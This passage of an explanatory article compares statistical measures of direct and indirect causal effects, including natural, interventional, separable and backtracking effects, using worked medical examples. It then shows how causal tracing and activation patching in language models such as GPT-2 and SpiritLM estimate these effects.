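| Direct effect | 0.425 × 0.20 + 0.575 × 0.68 | 0.476 | 0.3725 |

The indirect effect compares patients with and without the enzyme who have made the same choice about the drug. Diet doesn't affect the enzyme, so these patients eat equally well on average. The direct effect compares treated patients with untreated ones who have the same enzyme status, and those groups have very different diets. All of the error is therefore in the direct effect. The mediation formula's estimate of the natural indirect effect was much worse on the same data, at a tenth of the true value.

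The population intervention indirect effect offers the same protection for the same reason. That effect, 0.08575, includes only the change for treated patients. Peña's measure also includes the 0.00175 that the population would gain if untreated patients' enzyme rose to its treated level. Epidemiologists had already used this contrast in *Causal Effect of Chronic Pain on Mortality Through Opioid Prescriptions* (Inoue and colleagues, 2022), a study of 13,884 American adults. As Wen and colleagues describe it, the study's measure leaves everyone's pain as it is and changes opioid use from its level without chronic pain to its level with it.

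The indirect effect stays at exactly 0.0875 partly because of how we set up the example. Diet changes the enzyme's benefit by the same amount whether or not the patient takes the drug, so the effects of good and bad diets cancel out over the whole population. Suppose instead that diet matters only for patients who have both the drug and the enzyme. The enzyme then adds 0.49 for people who chose the drug and 0.10 for everyone else, and the indirect effect is 0.35 × 0.295, or about 0.103. If a coin flip decided who took the drug, the indirect effect would be 0.0875.

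Both numbers are correct, but they describe different populations. The formula gives the effect of changing everyone's enzyme while they keep the drug they chose and the diet that went with that choice. It no longer gives the result of shuffling treatments, because shuffling would separate the drug from the diet. Interpreting the formula as the effect of changing the enzyme requires the same assumptions as the population intervention indirect effect, so a hidden cause that affected the mediator would still bias the estimate.

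### Bounding the direct effect with a proxy

For the direct effect, Peña uses a measured proxy of the hidden cause. Suppose nobody recorded what patients ate, but each patient answered one question about whether their diet was good or poor. The answer is right 80 percent of the time, and mistakes are equally common regardless of the patient's treatment, enzyme level and recovery.

Adjusting for the answer removes some of the confounding. Among patients with the enzyme, the recovery rates are now as follows.

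| | Says diet is poor | Says diet is good |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.168 | 0.30 |
| Treated | 0.80 | 0.932 |

The difference between treated and untreated patients is 0.632 in both columns. Without the adjustment it was 0.68, and the true effect is 0.50. The estimated direct effect falls from 0.476 to 0.449, still well above the true 0.3725.

*On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (Peña, 2020) shows that the partly adjusted effect lies between the unadjusted effect and the true one, provided that the confounder affects the outcome in the same direction in treated and untreated people. Here the adjustment lowered the estimate, so the true direct effect must be lower still, at most 0.449. With a question that people answered correctly 95 percent of the time, the upper limit would be 0.40.

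The condition concerns the hidden cause, but researchers can check it using the proxy. If the outcome moves in the same direction with the proxy in both treatment groups, the result applies. In the table, patients who say they eat well recover more often in both rows. Researchers still have to make an assumption about the pattern of mistakes in these reports, because the limit could be wrong if patients who recovered were more inclined to remember eating well.

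The result usually holds even when its condition fails. In 10,000 simulated cases, Peña found that the condition held in 4,891, and in all of these the partly adjusted effect was between the other two. It was also between them in 4,460 of the remaining 5,109, but a researcher whose data don't meet the condition cannot tell whether theirs is an exception. *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (2021) covers some cases in which the confounder helps treated people and harms untreated ones. If the help is at least as large as the harm, and some further conditions hold, both estimates are too high, so the smaller one is still an upper limit.

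This gives only an upper limit on the direct effect. The enzyme data with the proxy don't rule out a direct effect far below 0.449, and a proxy little better than guessing would hardly change the estimate.

### Effects that take years to appear

Peña also uses the new measures to bound long-term effects by combining experimental and observational data. Estimating long-term effects is a common problem because trials often end before the outcome of interest can be measured.

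Suppose a trial of the enzyme drug lasted only a week, long enough to measure the drug's effect on the enzyme but not on recovery, which takes a year. Hospital records cover the whole year and include patients' drug use, enzyme levels and recovery. They don't include diet, so we can't simply compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients. But we can combine the drug's effect on the enzyme in the trial with the relationship between the enzyme and recovery in the records, which gives the indirect effect of 0.0875.

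If we also know that the drug's direct action does no harm on average, 0.0875 is a lower limit on its total effect. We can use the proxy to get an upper limit. Half of patients take the drug, so in this example the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, which can be at most 0.0875 + 0.449, or about 0.54. The true total of 0.46 lies in this range. The range is wide, but it excludes both zero and the 0.5635 we would get by comparing treated and untreated patients in the records.

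The lower limit depends on the assumption about harm. A drug that stimulated a helpful enzyme while slowly damaging the liver would also have a positive indirect effect, and a week-long trial would be unlikely to reveal the damage.

### When the reference is clear

Peña concedes that natural effects are informative when there is a clear reference value, as with the enzyme drug. A company might need the natural or the total indirect effect, depending on what it plans to sell, but would have little use for their average, 0.0875.

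Sometimes a policy supplies a reference value even for a characteristic like race. Wen and colleagues discuss non-White applicants who remove signs of their race from their résumés. Studies have found that this can get them more interviews, but its effect on job offers is less clear, since employers may still discriminate after meeting them. To predict the effect on hiring, we would set the race that the résumé suggests to "White" for every applicant. Averaging over the races of current applicants would instead estimate the effect of a change that nobody is trying to make.

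In the remaining cases, like the ban on asking about sex, neither value is a better reference than the other, but reporting the natural indirect effect from both starting points still seems more informative than reporting their average. If the remaining gap is 12 points when employers treat everyone as men and 6 when they treat everyone as women, a reader can work out the average for any mix of applicants, but can't recover the 12 and the 6 from an average of 9. The average has the advantage that it can still be estimated when treatment and outcome have a hidden common cause, which is generally not true of the two separate figures. Applicants' sex has few plausible causes that also affect hiring, so this advantage matters less in the example that prompted the new measures than in studies of drugs or chronic pain. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (Peña, 2026) defines newer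 direct and indirect effects that again require a reference value.

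## What do the other alternatives tolerate, and what do they give up?

Researchers can estimate the population intervention indirect effect and Peña's 2023 indirect effect when a hidden cause, such as diet, affects both treatment and outcome. They can't estimate either one when a hidden cause affects both treatment and mediator, or when there is a recanting witness. Statisticians have proposed other measures for those cases.

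### Effects on the people who took the treatment

Vansteelandt and VanderWeele (2012), in *Natural direct and indirect effects on the exposed*, consider only the people who actually had treatment x:

direct effect on the exposed = mean of Y − Y(x*, M) among people with X = x

indirect effect on the exposed = mean of Y(x*, M) − Y(x*) among people with X = x

Here M is the mediator value each person actually has. For some treatments, only this group matters. A hospital may want to know how many of its infected patients would have survived without the infection, but it doesn't need to know what would happen if the other patients were infected.

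In the original enzyme example, which leaves out diet, the direct effect on people who take the drug is again 0.425. Their recovery rate would fall from 0.70 to 0.275 if they stopped taking the drug but kept the same enzyme level. This calculation doesn't use the enzyme level they would have had without the drug. So it still works if a hidden gene raises the enzyme and also makes people more likely to take the drug, as long as the gene doesn't affect recovery in any other way.

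The indirect effect seems to need stronger conditions, although Vansteelandt and VanderWeele say it doesn't, and Fulcher and colleagues repeat this. It includes the mean of Y(x*) among treated people, which depends on the enzyme level they would have had without the drug. If that level is 40 percent, as before, the indirect effect is 0.275 − 0.24 = 0.035. But if the gene is common among people who take the drug, perhaps 55 percent of them would have had the enzyme anyway. The rate without the drug would then be 0.255 and the indirect effect 0.02, even though the data are the same. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* lists the assumptions separately for each mean that goes into an effect, which helps prevent this kind of mistake.

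A hidden cause of both treatment and outcome biases the estimates of the direct and indirect effects. In the diet example, the true effects on people who take the drug are 0.425 direct and 0.0665 indirect, while the formulas give 0.56 and 0.0035.

Vansteelandt and VanderWeele also give a method for cases with a recanting witness. In the headache example, the recovery rate for patients on the drug who use aspirin as they would have without the drug was 0.46 if the same people get headaches either way, and 0.34 if the drug reverses who gets them. Their method adds the assumption that, among people with the same headache status, aspirin would help both treatment groups equally if everyone took the drug, which gives 0.46. If the drug reverses who gets headaches, this assumption is false, because someone with a headache off the drug would have none on it, and aspirin would then do nothing for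 them.

No data can test this assumption. Vansteelandt and VanderWeele recommend it as a default because it fails only when treatment, mediator and confounder all interact, which they consider uncommon. They also advise repeating the analysis with other values. In a randomized trial, effects on the exposed equal the natural effects for the whole population, so the method can also estimate the latter.

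Vansteelandt and VanderWeele applied it to 2.6 million American births from 2003, with prenatal care as X, pre-eclampsia (a disorder involving high blood pressure in pregnancy) as M, and preterm birth as Y. Smoking is a recanting witness, since good care may persuade women to stop, and smoking makes pre-eclampsia less likely but preterm birth more likely. Among women with inadequate care, 12.4 percent of births were preterm. If these women had received adequate care but their pre-eclampsia had stayed the same, an estimated 6.1 percent would have been. The effect through pre-eclampsia was only 0.02 percentage points, and changing the untestable assumption made almost no difference. The measure of adequate care is a more serious problem, because it depends partly on the length of the pregnancy, which also determines whether a birth is preterm. They present the analysis only as an illustration.

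### Drawing the mediator at random

Natural effects run into trouble with a recanting witness because they give each person their own M(x*). Interventional effects instead give each person a random draw, G(x*), from the distribution the mediator would have if everyone had x*:

interventional direct effect = mean of Y(x, G(x*)) − Y(x*, G(x*))

interventional indirect effect = mean of Y(x, G(x)) − Y(x, G(x*))

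Geneletti proposed a direct effect of this kind in 2007, and VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins popularized the approach in 2014. The indirect effect keeps the treatment at x, so it corresponds to the total indirect effect, not Pearl's natural indirect effect.

Suppose L is a measured recanting witness, and there is no hidden confounding in any of the three places. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* gives the formula, which without other covariates is

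E[Y(x, G(x*))] = Σₗ Σₘ E[Y | X = x, L = l, M = m] × P(L = l | X = x) × P(M = m | X = x*)

Half of patients on the drug have a headache, and half of untreated patients take aspirin. If patients on the drug drew their aspirin use at random from the untreated distribution, 25 percent would have a headache and no aspirin, and the recovery rate would be 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.40. We don't need to know whether the same people get headaches with and without the drug, because the random draw makes aspirin use independent of who has a headache.

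But the random draw makes aspirin use independent of the headaches that people take it for. Half of the patients on the drug also take aspirin, and patients on the drug recover at a rate of 0.46. If the half taking aspirin were instead chosen at random, the rate would fall to 0.40. The interventional effects therefore add up to the difference in recovery rates between two populations with randomly assigned aspirin, which is generally not the total effect.

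The interventional indirect effect in this example is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, because the drug doesn't change how many people take aspirin. But if the drug changes who gets headaches, it also changes who takes aspirin, and the people who take it are the ones who need it. The total indirect effect is then 0.46 − 0.34 = 0.12. So a treatment can act through a mediator even when the interventional indirect effect is zero.

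Researchers use these effects when they can't plausibly rule out a recanting witness. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data*, a recent example, uses them in a setting where the treatment affects a common cause of the microbiome and the outcome.

### Splitting the treatment

Separable effects build on Robins and Richardson's suggestion that one might divide the enzyme drug into two components. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser later developed this idea into a general approach to mediation. One component, X_M, acts on the mediator, and the other, X_Y, acts directly on the outcome. In existing data, everyone has both components or neither. The separable direct effect is the mean change in Y from setting X_Y to x while X_M stays at x*, and the separable indirect effect is the mean change in Y from setting X_M to x while X_Y stays at x*.

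The key assumption is that X_M affects the outcome only through the mediator, and that X_Y doesn't affect the mediator. If that holds, a trial of the enzyme drug without its stimulating ingredient should find a recovery rate of 56 percent. Separable effects have no clear meaning unless the treatment can believably be split into X_M and X_Y. They also don't help with hidden confounding, since we would still need to know how people who chose not to take the drug would do if given only one of its ingredients.

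A recanting witness is less of a problem if only one component affects it. For example, the ingredient that treats the disease might also cause headaches, while the other ingredient affects only aspirin use. Researchers can then estimate the effect of giving the first ingredient alone, but the estimate includes the effect of any aspirin that patients take for those headaches.

In *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference*, Sarvet, Stensrud and Wen (2023) point out that, under suitable assumptions, the mediation formula gives the natural, separable and interventional direct effects. These effects can differ when the assumptions fail, so a researcher needs to decide which one the result should represent.

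### Keeping natural effects and adding information

Another option is to still estimate natural effects but collect data on more than X, M and Y, such as an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable changes the treatment, shares no causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. In the linear version of the school program, joining adds two hours of homework and 11 points, and each hour of homework adds three points. Suppose the school offers places by lottery, and half of the winners join as a result. Winners then do one more hour of homework on average and score 5.5 points higher. Dividing both figures by one half gives the correct effects of joining, two hours and 11 points, even if intelligence affects both who joins and how well they score.

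To estimate how many points an hour of homework adds, we need a second instrument besides the lottery, such as a separate lottery for a quiet study room. If winning a room adds one hour of homework and three points, the indirect effect is 2 × 3 = 6 points. *Network Mendelian randomization* describes using genetic variants as instruments in mediation analysis. A variant that also affects the outcome in some other way would invalidate the results.

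Multiplying the two effects works here because the model is linear and everyone responds the same way. If homework helps more inside the program, the study-room lottery gives the average effect of homework over students inside and outside the program, and the product may not equal the natural or the total indirect effect. Each lottery also reveals effects only for the students whose behavior it changes.

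Proximal mediation analysis uses proxies of the hidden cause instead. Peña's method used a single proxy to get an upper limit on the direct effect, but two suitable proxies can sometimes remove the confounding completely. Suppose each patient in the diet example answers the question about their diet, with 80 percent accuracy, and also has a blood test that is 70 percent accurate. Among patients who have both the drug and the enzyme, the results are as follows.

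| Blood test | Say they eat well | Recover |
|---|---|---|
| Indicates poor diet | 58 percent | 84 percent |
| Indicates good diet | 74 percent | 92 percent |

The recovery rate is 8 points higher when the share who say they eat well is 16 points higher, or half a point for each point. In the whole population, 50 percent say they eat well, 8 points fewer than in the first row. If everyone had the drug and the enzyme, the recovery rate should therefore be 4 points lower than in that row, or 80 percent. This is the true rate, whereas the observed rate among treated patients with the enzyme was 89 percent. The same calculation for untreated patients with the enzyme gives the true rate of 30 percent. Putting both rates into the mediation formula gives the correct natural indirect effect of 0.035.

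We didn't need to know how accurate either proxy was, but we assumed that their errors were unrelated to each other and to everything else in the example. The blood test must also carry some information about diet, since otherwise the two rows would be the same. A more complicated hidden cause requires more detailed proxies.

If no instruments or proxies are available, a sensitivity analysis can show how the result depends on what we assume about the hidden cause. In the diet example, the observed data don't tell us how much the enzyme would help people on the drug if they stopped taking it. Call this benefit b. Among people not on the drug, the benefit is 0.01. If diet doesn't affect the enzyme, then

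natural indirect effect = 0.35 × (0.50 × 0.01 + 0.50 × b)

Setting b to 0.01 gives the confounded estimate of 0.0035, and setting it to its true value of 0.19 gives 0.035. If we know only that b lies between −1 and 1, the effect could be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.18.

As this example suggests, sensitivity analyses need assumptions about the hidden cause, and their bounds can be too wide to be useful. *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (2018) makes both criticisms. In an observational study, a sensitivity analysis must also account at once for all three places where confounding can occur, which makes the results hard to interpret. VanderWeele and Chiba (2014), in *Sensitivity analysis for direct and indirect effects*, provide a technique that allows for a recanting witness.

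*Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* is a recent study of CPR by bystanders, in which the mediator is whether the patient's heart starts beating again before they reach the hospital. The study reports E-values, which measure how strongly a hidden cause would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away an estimate. These address hidden differences between patients who do and don't get CPR, but not the possibility that the patient's heart rhythm is a recanting witness, which arises because rhythm is first recorded after compressions have begun. The study treats its estimates adjusted for rhythm as a conservative lower bound. That needs its own justification, because adjusting for something the treatment affects can bias an estimate in either direction.

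### Changing the circumstances

Peña's backtracking effects, from October 2026, have a different purpose. His example is an employee who starts working from home (X), which changes how much time she spends collaborating with colleagues (M) and how productive she is (Y). The natural effects describe what would happen if someone switched her to working from home and changed nothing else about her life. But people usually start working from home for a reason, such as a difficult commute or a relative who needs care, and that reason may also affect their productivity.

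Peña therefore keeps the structural equations as they are and changes the background circumstances. For the backtracking direct effect, we start with a person who has X = x* and draw new circumstances from a chosen distribution. We keep only the draws that lead to X = x and leave M unchanged, then average the change in Y over them. For the indirect effect, we keep the draws in which X is still x* but M takes the value that x would have given it in the original circumstances.

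In Peña's example, Y = X + M + v, where v is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The natural direct effect is 1. The backtracking direct effect is 0.65 if the new circumstances lower the average of v from 0.50 to 0.15, and 1.35 if they raise it to 0.85.

The natural indirect effect is zero, because switching the treatment raises M by one for half the people and lowers it by one for the other half. The backtracking indirect effect is 0.45 with the lower average of v. The new circumstances favor high values of M, so 90 percent of the draws we keep are for people whose M rises. That adds 0.80 to the average outcome, and the fall in v subtracts 0.35.

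Peña suggests treating the distribution of new circumstances as a policy, such as a subsidy for home offices or childcare, and comparing the effects of different policies. That could be useful to an employer, but he says it answers a different question from the natural effects. It also doesn't solve hidden confounding, because the calculation starts from a complete causal model.

### Has the question changed?

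One objection to many of these measures is that researchers choose them because they can estimate them. A researcher who wants a natural effect but can't estimate it because of a recanting witness may estimate an interventional effect instead, then discuss it as if it were the natural effect. Sarvet and colleagues call this error "identity slippage" and compare it to the familiar mistake of estimating an association and then describing it as an effect.

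They reviewed 22 articles that develop measures based on random draws of the mediator, and nearly all recommended these measures because researchers can estimate them when they can't estimate natural effects. They then examined 16 applied studies of interventional effects. Of the 14 that gave a reason for their choice, 12 gave this one. Only five studies mentioned in the abstract that they had estimated interventional effects. In the discussion or conclusion of the main text, 11 of 15 studies made claims that didn't distinguish interventional effects from natural ones. Some, for example, reported the percentage of the total effect that the mediator explained, although interventional effects don't generally add up to the total effect.

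Sarvet and colleagues counted a section as a case of slippage unless at least one claim in it was clearly about the interventional effect. Their figures therefore include vague writing as well as definite mistakes. Even so, a reader of most of these studies would probably not have realized that the question had changed.

Defenders of interventional effects reply that answering a nearby question is better than answering none. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, whom Sarvet and colleagues quote, wrote in 2017 that these effects are "in some sense the best we may be able to do" when there is a recanting witness. Some defenders argue that the nearby question is better than the original. *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* describes interventional effects as more relevant to policy, and Naimi and colleagues had already argued that natural effects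 are of no use for policy.

Whether the new question is better depends on the case. A hospital has good reason to ask about the patients who caught an infection, even apart from any statistical advantages. An interventional effect would suit a health service that allocates limited screening appointments by lottery. But nobody plans to give out aspirin without regard to who has a headache, so in that example the interventional effect is mainly a substitute for something we can't estimate.

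Sarvet and colleagues would prefer that researchers choose one quantity that matches their question and not treat others as alternatives. This seems too strict, because it is fine to move to a question the data can answer. But the abstract should say that the question has changed, and the conclusions should be about the new question.

The table below shows which measures researchers can still estimate when a hidden common cause is in one of the three places and the measure's other assumptions hold. If the mediator and outcome share a hidden cause, they can estimate only the total effect. Instruments and proxies can make estimation possible in some of the cases marked "no". The last column covers a measured recanting witness. The table omits backtracking effects because they require a complete model.

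| Measure | Hidden cause of treatment and mediator | Hidden cause of mediator and outcome | Hidden cause of treatment and outcome | Measured recanting witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Controlled direct effect, or an average of controlled effects such as Peña's 2023 direct effect | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Natural direct, natural indirect and total indirect effects | No | No | No | No |
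| Population intervention indirect effect | No | No | Yes | No |
| Peña's 2023 indirect effect | No | No | Yes | No |
| Direct effect on the exposed | Yes | No | No | With an extra assumption |
| Indirect effect on the exposed | No | No | No | With an extra assumption |
| Interventional direct and indirect effects | No | No | No | Yes |
| Separable direct and indirect effects | No | No | No | If only one component affects it |

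## How does causal tracing measure an indirect effect in a language model?

Researchers can't observe the same patient both taking and not taking a drug at the same time, but they can run a language model on two slightly different prompts, then rerun it on one of them with some activations copied from the other run. This lets them calculate natural effects directly, once they have chosen the treatment, the mediator and the outcome.

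### Choosing X, M and Y

The treatment is a change of prompt. Suppose we want to know how a model completes "Kyoto is in the country of" with "Japan". We compare this prompt, called the clean prompt x, with a corrupted prompt x* that differs only in the subject, such as "Beijing is in the country of". The total effect is how much more likely "Japan" becomes when the subject is Kyoto instead of Beijing.

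The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing the two reveals activations that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those the model uses to work out that the answer should be a country, because the model needs those for both prompts. The model may therefore still need an activation whose measured effect is zero.

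The mediator M is an activation at a chosen layer and position, such as the residual stream at "Kyoto" after layer 10. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The indirect effect is uninformative for some choices of M. Overwriting the vector for "Beijing" before the first layer amounts to changing the word, and the last layer's vector at the final token completely determines the prediction. In both cases the indirect effect equals the total effect, regardless of how the model works in between.

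The outcome is usually the probability of the right answer or a logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the right answer minus its logit for a wrong one, here "Japan" minus "China". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference, partly because probabilities can hide components that work against the right answer. If "Japan" already has a probability of 0.02, an activation that works against it can hardly lower that probability further.

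### The runs

With these choices made, the procedure is as follows.

1. Clean run: give the model the clean prompt, save its activations and record the outcome, Y(x).
2. Corrupted run: do the same with the corrupted prompt, which gives Y(x*).
3. Denoising run: give the model the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the chosen activation with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture. The outcome is Y(x*, M(x)).
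4. Noising run: give the model the clean prompt, but overwrite the chosen activation with its value from the corrupted run. The outcome is Y(x, M(x*)).

Causal tracing uses the first three runs and repeats the third for each combination of layer and token position. For a ten-token prompt and a model with 48 layers, this takes 480 denoising runs. Researchers then average the results over many prompts.

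The results below for the Kyoto prompt are invented. For simplicity, suppose that "Japan" and "China" are the only answers with more than a negligible probability.

| Run | Prompt | Source of the chosen activation | Probability of "Japan" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Kyoto | Kyoto | 0.73 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Beijing | Beijing | 0.02 | −4 |
| Denoising | Beijing | Kyoto | 0.12 | −2 |
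| Noising | Kyoto | Beijing | 0.27 | −1 |

In terms of probability, the effects are:

| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.73 − 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Natural indirect, from denoising | 0.12 − 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Total indirect, from noising | 0.73 − 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Natural direct | 0.27 − 0.02 | 0.25 |

The activation appears to carry 14 percent of the total effect when measured by denoising and 65 percent when measured by noising. Both runs swap the same two values of the activation, but the state of the rest of the model differs between them. In the denoising run, the rest of the model is still processing "Beijing" and strongly favors "China", so restoring one activation changes the output little. In the noising run, everything else favors "Japan", but losing the activation is enough to remove most of the total effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour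 and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, denoising gives Pearl's natural indirect effect, noising gives the total indirect effect, and the gap between them is the mediated interaction, which is 0.36 here.

Heimersheim and Nanda, like Pearl, describe the contrast between restoring and corrupting as one between sufficiency and necessity. If the model needs two heads together, restoring only one to a corrupted run does nothing, while corrupting only one in a clean run destroys the behavior. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the behavior back, while corrupting one does nothing. The first case matches the aspirin patient who needed both drugs, and the second matches the patient whom either drug would have cured.

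The gap between the two indirect effects here comes from the scale of the outcome, as in Pearl's threshold example. Measured as a logit difference, the total effect is 5 and both indirect effects are 2, so the activation carries 40 percent of the effect whichever way we patch. Changing the scale won't always close the gap, but a researcher who finds a gap in probabilities should check whether it remains in logits.

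### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5 and 2.4 percent. Their outcome is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it, which here is "he" over "she". The ratio rises from 0.14 to about 13 when "man" replaces "nurse".

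The original prompt is the reference value here, so x* is "nurse" and x is "man". To find the indirect effect, Vig and colleagues left "nurse" in the prompt and gave a neuron the value it would have had for "man":

indirect effect = mean of Y(x*, M(x)) / Y(x*) − 1

This is Pearl's natural indirect effect divided by the reference outcome. The total and direct effects have the same form. For the nurse prompt, the total effect is about 93, so the ratio becomes about 94 times as large.

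The neuron experiments used 2,873 prompts, made by putting 169 occupations into 17 sentence templates, and patched activations at the occupation word. The attention-head experiments used sentences from two existing datasets, WinoBias and Winogender. An example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" or "was screaming" depending on whom "she" refers to. The treatment changed "she" to "he", and the mediator was a head's attention weight on each earlier word, measured at the pronoun.

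In the smallest standard GPT-2, the average total effect on the occupation prompts was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training. On WinoBias, patching 10 of the model's 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads selected were all in layers 4 and 5. About 4 percent of the neurons were enough to match the effect of patching every neuron. Vig and colleagues concluded that gender bias is concentrated in a small part of the network. That is partly right, but many of the remaining heads and neurons reduced the effect. Patching everything therefore measures a net effect, which a few components can match even if the others are active.

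The effects of patching neurons one at a time added up to only 4.0, while patching them together gave an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues took this as evidence that neurons reinforce one another, but some of the gap must come from using a ratio. If a hundred neurons each raised the ratio by 5 percent regardless of the others, their separate effects would add up to 5, while their joint effect would be 1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 130. In logit differences, which here are the logarithm of the ratio, the hundred effects would add up to the joint effect. For the attention heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3 percent, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect.

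The strongest neuron effects were in the first layer and the word embeddings (the initial vectors for each token). We should expect this however the model handles gender, because overwriting the embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is nearly the same as changing the word. The attention effects were concentrated in the middle layers, which is more informative.

### Restoring facts one state at a time

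Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, recalls facts such as the Space Needle's location. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, rather than by substituting a second subject. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. They then restored one clean hidden state at a time, where a hidden state is the residual stream at one layer and token position. Their indirect effect is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. With the noisy prompt as x*, this is Pearl's natural indirect effect.

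They did this for 1,000 factual statements that the model completed correctly without noise, using ten samples of noise for each. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean runs and 8.5 percent in the corrupted ones.

| What they restored | Where | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last token of the subject, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten feed-forward layers | Last token of the subject | 6.6 points |
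| Ten attention layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention layers | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 points |

The total effect was 18.6 points, so restoring a single vector in the middle of the network recovered nearly half of it. (According to the appendix, restoring this vector raised the probability to 15.0 percent, which would make its effect 6.5 points rather than 8.7.) Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, but the earlier site, at the end of the subject's name, was a new finding.

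We can't add these shares up across layers, because the patched residual stream at layer 15 includes what the earlier layers computed at that position. For the same reason, a high score at layer 15 shows that information about the subject passes through that point, but not that the model looks up the fact there.

Meng and colleagues restored hidden states again while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. Holding attention at its corrupted values instead produced no such change. The effect measured this way is a path-specific effect of the kind Pearl defined. These results are better evidence than the original scores that the middle feed-forward layers are essential to recall.

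The size of the peak depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda repeated the feed-forward experiment with 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, instead of adding noise. With replacement, the clear peak that noise produced around layer 16 was no longer noticeable. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, depending on how many layers they patched at once. They suspect that noise disrupts the model by giving its layers inputs unlike those they normally receive, and they recommend replacement.

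Adding noise to the subject and replacing it with another subject set different reference values, so the two methods measure different natural indirect effects. Restoring a state tests whether it can supply a subject obscured by the noise or, after replacement, override a different subject. Overriding seems harder, which may explain some of the difference in results. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results with noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak.

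The location of the peak also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that recall is concentrated in early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL and a Llama model, but in early attention layers in Qwen models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It finds the early feed-forward site in all four, including Qwen, where early attention plays only a secondary part. The two studies therefore differ on whether attention is the main contributor to early recall in Qwen.

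### The same facts, spoken aloud

Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, applied Meng and colleagues' procedure to SpiritLM to test whether a spoken question activates the same mechanisms for recalling facts as a written one. SpiritLM accepts both text and speech, and is built on the text model Llama 2 with further training on speech converted into tokens.

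They took the original factual prompts, made spoken versions with a speech synthesizer, and kept those the model could answer. They had to align each recording with its text to find which tokens carried the subject. They then added noise to those tokens and restored clean activations as before, so their indirect effect again matches Pearl's definition. With written prompts, SpiritLM's results were almost identical to Llama 2's, with strong effects at the subject in the early and middle layers and at the final token in the upper layers. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, but still visible around the subject.

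Modica and colleagues conclude that the recall mechanism carries over only partially from text to speech. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. The indirect effects are raw differences between runs, not shares of the total effect. If noise does less damage to a spoken prompt, there is less to restore, and every indirect effect will be smaller even if the mechanism is the same. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* normalizes its effects because the damage from corruption varies widely between models. A spoken name may also take up many more tokens than a written one, so restoring a single position would bring back less of it. Modica and colleagues say they can't rule out noise or an imperfect match between speech and text tokens.

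### Tracing many components at once

Patching one activation at a time can miss a group of components that matter only together. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the set of components, up to a chosen size, with the largest joint effect. Trying every set is impossible because even in the smallest standard GPT-2, there are about 10 billion billion ways to choose 14 of the 144 attention heads.

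Vig and colleagues had used two shortcuts. One takes the components with the highest individual scores. The other is a greedy search, which repeatedly adds whichever component helps most given those already chosen. Yan and colleagues instead give each component a weight w between 0 and 1 and run the model with a mixture:

patched value = (1 − w) × value in the current run + w × value from the other prompt

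A weight of 0 leaves the component alone and a weight of 1 patches it fully. Because the weights are continuous, the method can adjust them all at once by gradient descent to improve the joint score. One penalty discourages large weights, and a second, proportional to w(1 − w), pushes each weight toward 0 or 1. Both penalties grow during the search, which stops when few enough components have a weight above one half. Those components are the chosen set.

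They define two scores. For gender bias, they use Vig and colleagues' formula, so with the original prompt as the reference value, the score is the natural indirect effect of the whole set. For facts, they run the model on the original prompt, patch in activations from a noisy version, and measure how far the probability of the right answer falls:

score = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x*))

With the noisy prompt as x*, this is the total indirect effect. Meng and colleagues also used noise but patched in the opposite direction, so their results measure a different effect. The reported scores for facts go up to about 21,000. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so those scores must come from some other formula.

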